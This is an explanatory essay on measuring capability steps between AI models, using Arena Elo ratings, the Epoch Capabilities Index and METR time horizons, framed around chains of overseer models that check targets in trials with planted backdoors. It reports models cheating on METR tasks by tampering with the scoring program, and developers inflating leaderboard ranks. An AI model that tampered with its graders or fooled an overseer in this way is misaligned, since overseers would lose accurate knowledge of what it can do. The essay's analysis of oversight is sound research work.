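People may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the differences in answer length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and list items to the fit:

log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + effect of the style differences

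The strengths then describe how the two models would do if their answers looked alike in these respects.

The correction for style can be as large as the step between successive models. Judging by prices and vote counts, the same Anthropic model seems to appear in two Arena tables, with 1489 points in the main table and 1508 in a slightly earlier one without style control. It is 14 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 in the main table and 7 points ahead in the other.

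Style control adjusts only for features that someone has chosen to measure, so flattery, a confident tone and errors that the reader doesn't notice still affect the ratings. It may also adjust too much, since some answers are longer because they cover more.

Even a perfectly corrected Elo-style rating would still measure preference. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On the text leaderboard in mid-November, however, the highest-rated OpenAI model had 1485 points, 17 fewer than Fable 5.1.

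### Choosing the winner in advance

A high place on the leaderboard is good publicity, so developers have reason to aim for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased variants of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

One test of how much a company could gain from multiple submissions used two identical copies of a small model, submitted under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual, but a company that can withdraw the lower score gains those points without improving its model. Two different variants of a larger model, also submitted for the test, scored 1059 and 1097.

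How far this goes with more variants is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they give the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Luck alone would produce less than either. If all the variants are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the best of 10 will be about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. Anything beyond that has to come from real differences between the variants. In that case the company has found a version that voters really do like better, which is a legitimate reason to test several. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses. They want the site to limit the number of variants and to publish every score. (Many of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

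Training on the leaderboard's data has a larger effect. Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from leaderboard prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, equivalent to about 200 points. The model gained little on other tasks. A developer who trained each new model to do well in an internal oversight contest could inflate that rating in the same way, and would then need another contest to check whether the step was real.

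The reweighting that LMArena introduced in 2025 addresses another criticism in the paper, that some companies' models appeared far more often than others', but it doesn't address selection among private variants.

### Ties on easy prompts

Easy prompts shrink the Elo gap between two models. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one both get it right, and the vote is a tie or a coin toss. If 80% of prompts are like this and the stronger model wins 90% of the contests on the rest, its overall win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, which is a lead of 56 Elo points. On the hard prompts alone, its lead is 382 points.

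Arena also publishes a version of its table that leaves out ties, which are about a quarter of the votes for the leading models. Without ties, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 grows from 19 points to 25. The gap between the top model and a version of Meta's much older Llama 3 grows from 249 points to 356, which raises the top model's expected win rate from 81% to 89%.

Leaving out ties only partly solves the problem, because many people pick a side even when they see no real difference, and those votes still count. It also treats two excellent answers the same as two bad ones. As models improve, more of the prompts people ordinarily type become easy for all of them. That may be one reason the top 40 are so close together, and it means steps on the leaderboard can shrink while steps on hard tasks stay the same or grow.

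### The case for ratings

Most of these failures come from the particular contest, in which strangers ask whatever they like and vote on short answers. The rating method itself works with any contest that has a winner, and it has some advantages over an ordinary test.

An Elo-style rating has no maximum. A 100-question test can't distinguish between two models that answer every question correctly, but one of them may still beat the other in direct contests. If a new model wins every contest, however, its best-fitting lead is infinite. Adding opponents of intermediate strength solves this problem. If A beats B 91% of the time and B beats C 91% of the time, A's lead over C is 800 points. That lead would be hard to measure directly because C would win only one contest in a hundred against A.

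A contest also doesn't need an answer key, only a way to decide who won. On the public leaderboard, a human reader decides, so the ratings stop indicating correctness once both answers are too hard for the reader to judge. A trial with planted backdoors avoids this problem because the staff can tell whether the overseer found them, even if the code is too intricate for anyone to review.

That trial is already a match, in which the target tries to get something past the overseer and one of them wins. A bootstrapping plan depends on the win rate, so effective compute or a test score would first have to be converted into it. However, the two sides do different jobs, so a model may need a separate rating for each role.

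The main drawback of Elo-style ratings is that they require many contests. In Arena's mid-November table, the margin of error is 10 points for the leading model, which has 4,273 votes, and 5 points for the runner-up, which has 20,779. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many contests. A company can automate trials with planted backdoors and run thousands of them, but only once it has at least a partly trained version of the new model.

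## Indices built from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each model is scored separately, so its score doesn't depend on voters' preferences or on which other models were in the comparison. But a single benchmark covers only a small part of the capability range that AI models have crossed since 2023. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, from easy to very hard, into one scale that covers a wider range.

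### Floor, steep middle and ceiling

Epoch AI has published ECI values for many models alongside their scores on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (contest problems for strong school students) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics). A dash marks a missing score.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
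| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.1 | – | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | – | 38% | 6% |
| o4-mini (high) | 143.5 | – | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

The two Llama models score far apart on GSM8K, but GPT-4 already gets 92%, which leaves later models almost no room to score higher. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B both get 1%, although Llama 3-8B is 9 points lower on the ECI.

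Between a benchmark's floor and ceiling, the measured size of a step depends on where the two models score. From GPT-4.1 to o4-mini, the OTIS score rises by 44 percentage points, and from o4-mini to GPT-5 by 9. On FrontierMath, the same two steps are 11 and 10 points. OTIS makes the second step look about a fifth the size of the first because o4-mini left few problems unsolved.

Converting scores to log-odds stretches the ends of the curve back out. But near 0% or 100%, log-odds depend on a handful of questions, a few of which may have faulty answer keys.

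### The curve and its three numbers

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They predict a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the logistic curve again, with a benchmark in place of an opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. It is steep if they are all about equally hard, because a model then goes from failing most of them to passing most of them within a few points of capability.

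Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, the calculation for ARC-AGI is

α(C − D) = 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)) = 72%

The same model should get 59% on WeirdML. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI distinguishes better between models near 145 ECI, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

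Educational testers have long used almost the same formula, under the name item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different exams. They apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. As a result, splitting a benchmark in half would make its questions count double in the fit.

### Fitting the numbers

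The fit estimates C, D and α together from a mostly empty table of scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

Models that have taken several tests make it possible to put those tests on a common scale. Suppose we already know the ECI capabilities of GPT-4.1 (136.3) and o4-mini (143.5), and want to place OTIS Mock AIME on the same scale. The models scored 38% and 82% on it, which are −0.49 and 1.52 in log-odds. The log-odds rise by 2.01 between the two models, so the slope is about 0.28 per ECI point, and the curve crosses 50% at about 138. We can now use the curve to place any other model that has taken OTIS. The curve predicts 96% for GPT-5, which scored 91%.

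The real fit doesn't treat any model's capability as known. It estimates all the capabilities, slopes and difficulties together, so GPT-5's lower-than-expected 91% would also slightly change the estimated slope and difficulty of OTIS, and therefore the estimated capability of every other model that took the test. If no model had taken both the old benchmarks and the new ones, nothing would connect the two ends of the scale. Elo ratings similarly need a chain of contests to connect the players.

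Ho and colleagues used least squares, which picks the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty for large values, which keeps a parameter from becoming extreme when the data barely constrain it.

Even a perfect fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference C − D matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves predictions unchanged. To fix both the zero point and the unit, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

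The public ECI instead sets its scale by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One original unit therefore equals about 24 ECI points. As with Celsius, the zero is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sizes of two steps can still be compared, as long as the curve is right.

Ho and colleagues measured the steps between three generations of GPT. In a fit that included older models, GPT-3 had a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 had 1.62 and GPT-5 had 2.61. The second step is 1.6 times the first, although many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. They may have been less surprised by GPT-5 because they had already seen GPT-4o, o3 and other releases in between. The value for GPT-3 also comes from sparse data and may be wrong.

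### What goes in, and how the values move

By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The time horizons measured by the research organisation METR are now among the inputs, so the two units partly agree by construction. Before fitting the scores, Epoch AI subtracts what a model would get by guessing and adjusts for faulty questions. For example, it found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers. This made 57% the highest possible score, so a raw score of 40% counts as 70%.

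If a model has results at several settings, Epoch AI now takes the best score on each benchmark. The ECI therefore describes a model at full effort, and a company may well run its overseer at a lower setting. Epoch's earlier table listed settings separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 with a large allowance for thinking and 138.1 without thinking, a difference of 4.4 points. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale, or about 13 ECI points, so running an overseer without thinking loses about four months of progress.

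Epoch AI has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which yields a range of plausible values for each model rather than a single best one. It reports the average and an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. In Epoch AI's list of leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, each with a margin of about 3 points. The 0.8-point difference is much smaller than those margins, but the margins alone don't show whether it is real, because the errors for two similar models can be correlated. A developer should ask for an interval for the difference itself, which the same fit can provide.

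The margin of error on a model's index score grows when the model scores near the top of its tests. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, if scores typically vary by 5 percentage points around 50%, the middle of the curve, that variation corresponds to about 1 ECI point. Under Epoch's assumptions, the variation shrinks to 2.2 percentage points at 95%, but the curve is so flat there that this corresponds to 2.2 ECI points. The current fit includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. An index has no theoretical maximum, but it needs new, harder tests to keep measuring stronger models.

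Every new result also changes the fit for every model. Claude 3 Opus was 1.05 points ahead of GPT-4 in the earlier table and is 0.32 points ahead in the later list, though neither model has changed. The scale depends on two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values are fixed by definition and so have no margin of error. If new data showed that the anchors were 10% further apart than previously thought and left the other capability gaps unchanged, those gaps would shrink by about 9% when measured in ECI points. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors too. A company that limited each step to, say, 5 points would have to recalculate its past steps with every edition before comparing a new step with them.

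A developer can also inflate an index by training models for the benchmarks in it. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that AI companies report in their own publications and once from benchmarks they don't report. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference could be due to chance.

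### Ten points at the bottom and ten at the top

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Under the ECI formula, a ten-point gain adds 10α to a model's log-odds of success on a benchmark, wherever the model starts. The value of α depends on the benchmark, so ten points multiply the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI but by about 2.2 on WeirdML. Unlike an Elo point, an ECI point therefore corresponds to a fixed change in odds only for a given benchmark.

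Few benchmarks can measure both a rise from 100 to 110 on an index and a rise from 140 to 150. GSM8K can measure the first and FrontierMath the second. Comparing the two rises requires linking these tests through a chain of other benchmarks, and every link depends on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve.

A straight line fits the data about as well as the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues tried one that goes flat at 0% and 100%. It explained 87% of the variation in scores, compared with 86% for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit. If one model moves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark and another moves from 85% to 95%, the steps are equal on the straight line, but on the logistic curve the second is about three times as large (1.21 in log-odds against 0.41). Both curves put the models in the same order.

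Overlapping benchmarks reduce this disagreement, since a model near the ceiling of one test is usually in the middle of a harder one. They can't remove it. Give every model a new score K = 2^(C/10) and every benchmark a new difficulty J = 2^(D/10). The formula becomes

score = K^a / (K^a + J^a), where a = 14.4α

and every predicted score is exactly what it was before. (With a = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry-Luce equation.) But on the new scale, going from 100 to 110 adds 1,024 and going from 140 to 150 adds 16,384, so the second jump is sixteen times the first. No benchmark result could ever favour one scale over the other.

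C is better than K for fitting because all benchmarks have curves of the same shape on it, but that is a reason of convenience. If K is as admissible as C, the scores don't even determine which of two steps is larger, which is the same problem as with hours and doublings. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling, so anyone who counts in hours is already using something like K.

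Education researchers face this problem with school test scores, where changing the scale can turn a growing gap between two pupils into a shrinking one.

The ECI's spacing still has some support. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, yet the leading models' scores rise roughly linearly over time, and scores in general rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. These trends make the scale useful for forecasting, but neither shows that an overseer at 140 copes with a target at 150 as well as an overseer at 100 copes with a target at 110.

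### Models with the same score and different skills

In Epoch's earlier table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both have ECI scores near 138, half a point apart. But on OTIS Mock AIME, a contest mathematics benchmark, Claude got 36% and Gemini 73%. Using the slope worked out above, that difference is equivalent to nearly 6 ECI points.

Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, knowing it couldn't describe a model completely. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it still explains on average 81% of the variation in scores. Its errors follow a pattern, however. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models score lower than predicted and Gemini models score higher. An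 analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension behind the scores, after general capability. Its author named this dimension "Claudiness", meaning good at code but poor at vision and mathematics.

A target with that profile could be level with its overseer on the index and well ahead of it at writing backdoors.

One fix is to calculate a separate index for each subject. For its mathematics and software indices, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only that subject's benchmarks. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model that scores 160 overall.

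These indices can show that one family of models is unusually good at something, but not that the whole field is improving faster in one subject than in another. If every model gained quickly in mathematics, the general fit would give the mathematics benchmarks steep slopes, and the faster gain wouldn't show up in the index. For the same reason, a 5-point step in mathematics is the gain in mathematics that usually accompanies a 5-point step overall, and it isn't necessarily as large as a 5-point step in software.

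The general index includes hardly any computer security tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks and refit everything to produce its Cyber ECI. That index is probably closer than the others to the skills involved in planting backdoors. But most of the fifteen or so security tests that Epoch AI gathered for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* measure how well a model can build attacks, so they are more informative about a dangerous target than about an overseer, whose job is to notice attacks.

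A more thorough fix, from 2026, gives each model four abilities instead of one, and gives each benchmark a weight for each ability. It predicts a model's score by adding up the weighted abilities, subtracting the benchmark's difficulty and applying the logistic curve, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four abilities that emerged seem to be abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, carrying out long tasks, and traditional question answering. This version predicts held-out scores far better than a single number does.

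It also includes human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts, and their results show most clearly why a single number is inadequate. People find ARC-AGI easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while for many models the reverse is true. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, which is below chance, experts scored 81%, and the best model scored 95%. The leading models are above every human group on the science axis, though these tests mostly reward wide recall rather than the ability to do research. On the puzzle axis, they are probably above the average person but below experts. So in a chain that starts with a human overseer, the first step can be positive on one axis and negative on another.

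The extra detail requires a lot of data, and only 6% of the cells in the table had scores. At first, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of four abilities. The results became consistent only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before, by more if more time has passed. The second assumption is a problem for measuring steps because, when a new model has few scores, its estimated lead over its predecessor partly reflects the time between them. Even with both assumptions, four out of ten runs placed some of the human groups and older models differently on the axis for long tasks.

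### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones. Its points are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's, as *Over eight months of progress in two* explains. The company uses this index to judge whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that compress two years of progress into one.

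It relies on a slope ratio, which is the rate at which the company's best models improved after a chosen date divided by the rate before it. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on the date chosen, according to *Overview*, a set of public notes on the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model).

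In a later statement, quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic gives the step in points. Eight leading Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.6 follow a line that rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it.

A simplified calculation shows why the slope ratio has such a wide range. Suppose the new line starts on the old trend and ends at Mythos Preview.

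| Start of the new line | Gain expected from the old trend | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months before | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 6 months before | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 months before | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

Every row uses the same model, so dividing its gap above the line by a shorter time makes the acceleration look faster. With only one model far above the line, the data can't show where the break belongs. Ho and colleagues tried a similar search for breaks on simulated data. When there was no acceleration, the search still reported one 38% of the time on average. The 5.8 points are more useful for measuring the size of a step because they don't depend on the choice of date.

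Several of the possible ratios are above 2, which on its own would suggest that the threshold had been passed. Anthropic concluded that it had not, because of what caused the gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) accepts that the gains are above trend but attributes them to factors other than AI-accelerated research, and *Overview* reports that the company credits advances made by its human researchers. Anthropic also says it holds this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. An index doesn't show why a model improved, so outsiders have to take the explanation largely on trust.

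The explanation makes no difference for oversight, because if Opus 4.6 had to check Mythos Preview's work, it would face the same gap whoever had the ideas behind the newer model. After early signs in training suggested a very capable model, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use an early version widely.

Neither of the next two releases advanced the frontier. Claude Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above the old trend line, within its normal error, and below Mythos Preview. One reader took this as a sign that Mythos Preview hadn't done much to speed up Anthropic's research, but the evidence is weak because Opus 4.7 came out within two months of Mythos Preview, which left little time for any speed-up to show. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, published in May, Anthropic (2026) again states that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Mythos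 Preview.

The slope ratio tracks only the company's best model at each date, so Opus 4.7 doesn't change it. Opus 4.7 would be more useful in a chain of overseers, because it is probably a little ahead of Opus 4.6 and is clearly behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have Opus 4.6 check Opus 4.7, and then Opus 4.7 check Mythos Preview, instead of having Opus 4.6 check Mythos Preview directly.

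## Task time horizons

A time horizon is easier to picture than an ECI score of 150, which doesn't show what work a model can do. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, not by how long the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

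### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, which takes a person 3 seconds, is to pick the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. One of the longer tasks, which takes 8 hours, is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

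To get these times, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in 2 hours, another in 8, and a third gives up, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.

Each model then attempts every task about eight times (six in later rounds), using a harness that gives it tools. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

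p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task. Each model has its own fitted horizon h and slope β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives a p of 80%.

This formula has the same form as the ECI formula, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But here the difficulty comes from timing people on the tasks, and the slope varies by model rather than by benchmark.

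The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer with a similar record would gain less from repeated attempts than one with a 50% chance of success on every task.

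### What a doubling means

The difference ln h − ln t depends only on the ratio h/t. So a model with a 4-hour horizon is as likely to complete a 2-hour task as a model with a 40-minute horizon is to complete a 20-minute task, if their slopes are equal. This makes it natural to express a step as a ratio of horizons, or as a number of doublings, log₂(h₂/h₁).

Doubling a model's time horizon is a smaller change than it sounds. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.4 each time task length doubles, a model whose horizon doubles goes from 50% to 60% success on tasks at its old horizon.

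Equal ratios may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. If a developer tested models in the flat range to set a limit on how many doublings an overseer can handle, that limit would allow steps that are too large at longer horizons.

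### Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% and 80%

In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the slope of the curve:

289 minutes / 27 minutes = 10.7, or 3.42 doublings

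An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39, and a 50% rate means log-odds of zero. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.39 over 3.42 doublings of task length, or about 0.4 per doubling. Each doubling reduces the model's odds of success by about a third.

That is an unusually flat curve. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. As tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out, the model fits this pattern, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

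So does OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had put at 2 hours 42 minutes a month before the Opus 4.5 result. Its 80% horizon was 32 minutes, and METR itself pointed out that this was longer than the figure for Opus 4.5. The OpenAI model's slope is 0.59 per doubling, so the two curves cross:

| Length of task | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 70% |
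| 4 hours | 53% | 42% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 18% |

Opus 4.5's time horizon is 0.8 doublings longer than the OpenAI model's at a 50% success rate but 0.2 doublings shorter at 80%, so which model ranks as more capable depends on the success rate used.

The reversal may be due to chance, since 27 and 32 minutes are close and even the intervals for the 50% horizons overlap widely (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). The curve also fits Opus 4.5 badly, because the model succeeded at about a quarter of the tasks that take 2 to 4 hours but about half of those that take 4 to 16. Most of the 2-to-4-hour tasks involve cybersecurity, so the curve's flat slope may partly reflect a weakness in that subject.

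For oversight, it might make sense to measure the overseer's time horizon at 80% success and the target's at 50%, because an overseer has to be reliable, while a target can do damage by succeeding only some of the time. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the overseer (32 minutes) and Opus 4.5 as the target (289 minutes), the gap is 3.2 doublings instead of 0.8.

Many overseers would need to be more reliable than 80%. Extending the two curves to 99% gives horizons of 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 45 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but these numbers mean very little. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

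### New tasks, different steps

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The changes were large enough to reverse the order of two steps:

| Model | Horizon, original suite | Step in doublings | Horizon, enlarged suite | Step in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 minutes | | 121 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 0.6 | 214 minutes | 0.8 |
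| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 1.1 | 320 minutes | 0.6 |

On METR's original task suite, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is about twice as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. On the enlarged suite, it is the smaller step, even though METR kept most of the old tasks.

METR also changed its harness at the same time. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.4 doublings ahead of o3 with the old harness and 1.1 ahead with the new one. Some of that change is random variation between runs, but o3 did significantly better with the old harness. In a check published in February 2026, METR (2026) found that the commercial agent programs Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own harnesses when running Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

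In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fit that had inflated the horizons of recent models by varying amounts. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings. All the horizons above predate the correction.

### Doubling times

The trend across many models is steadier than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues explain that the errors are highly correlated, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon. They found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The doubling time depends more on the period and the tasks:

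| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Two leading models released six months apart should differ by 0.9 doublings in time horizon if the doubling time is 207 days, and by 2.1 if it is 89 days.

Errors in the human times affect the steps between models less than they affect the horizons themselves. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and the task lengths were calculated without the failures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if every task's length is wrong by the same factor,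 so is every horizon, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The errors would not cancel if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the steps between the best models would look smaller than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

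### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite take 8 hours or more, and METR has human times for just 5 of those; the other lengths are estimates. By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing the suite as "nearly saturated".

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, has a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks. METR had earlier estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Even if that figure were exact, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview could be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.2 doublings. A developer that limited each step to one doubling couldn't tell whether Opus 4.6 was allowed to oversee Mythos Preview.

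Cheating adds another uncertainty. A model may find a way to pass a task without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, then has several people review them. In June 2026, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating. The lowest and highest values are 4.6 doublings apart.

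Neither extreme is clearly right. METR underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly if it counts a cheating run as a failure, and overestimates a model that couldn't if it counts the run as a success. The 270-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since the longest tasks in the original suite take about 30 hours. The lowest figure is the safest to assume when GPT-5.6 Sol is the overseer, but a higher one may be more appropriate when it is the target, because a model that can fool METR's marking program might also fool its overseer.

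### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR published results from a newer suite with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents these results as evidence about AI's ability to speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes press coverage reporting that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The longer tasks let the suite measure longer horizons, but most of the human times are now estimates, so the measurements are less certain.

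METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who didn't consider any of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve at them.

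### Horizons on real work

A horizon applies to a particular kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and computer use. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Time horizons can differ widely even within software. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that take 4 to 8 hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). A logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges reaches a 50% success rate at about 2.2 hours, and a work week is about 18 times as long. The same calculation for March, when the success rates were 23% and 13%, gives about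 50 minutes, so the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks doubled roughly every five months. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the chart badly overstates what AI can do on actual research.

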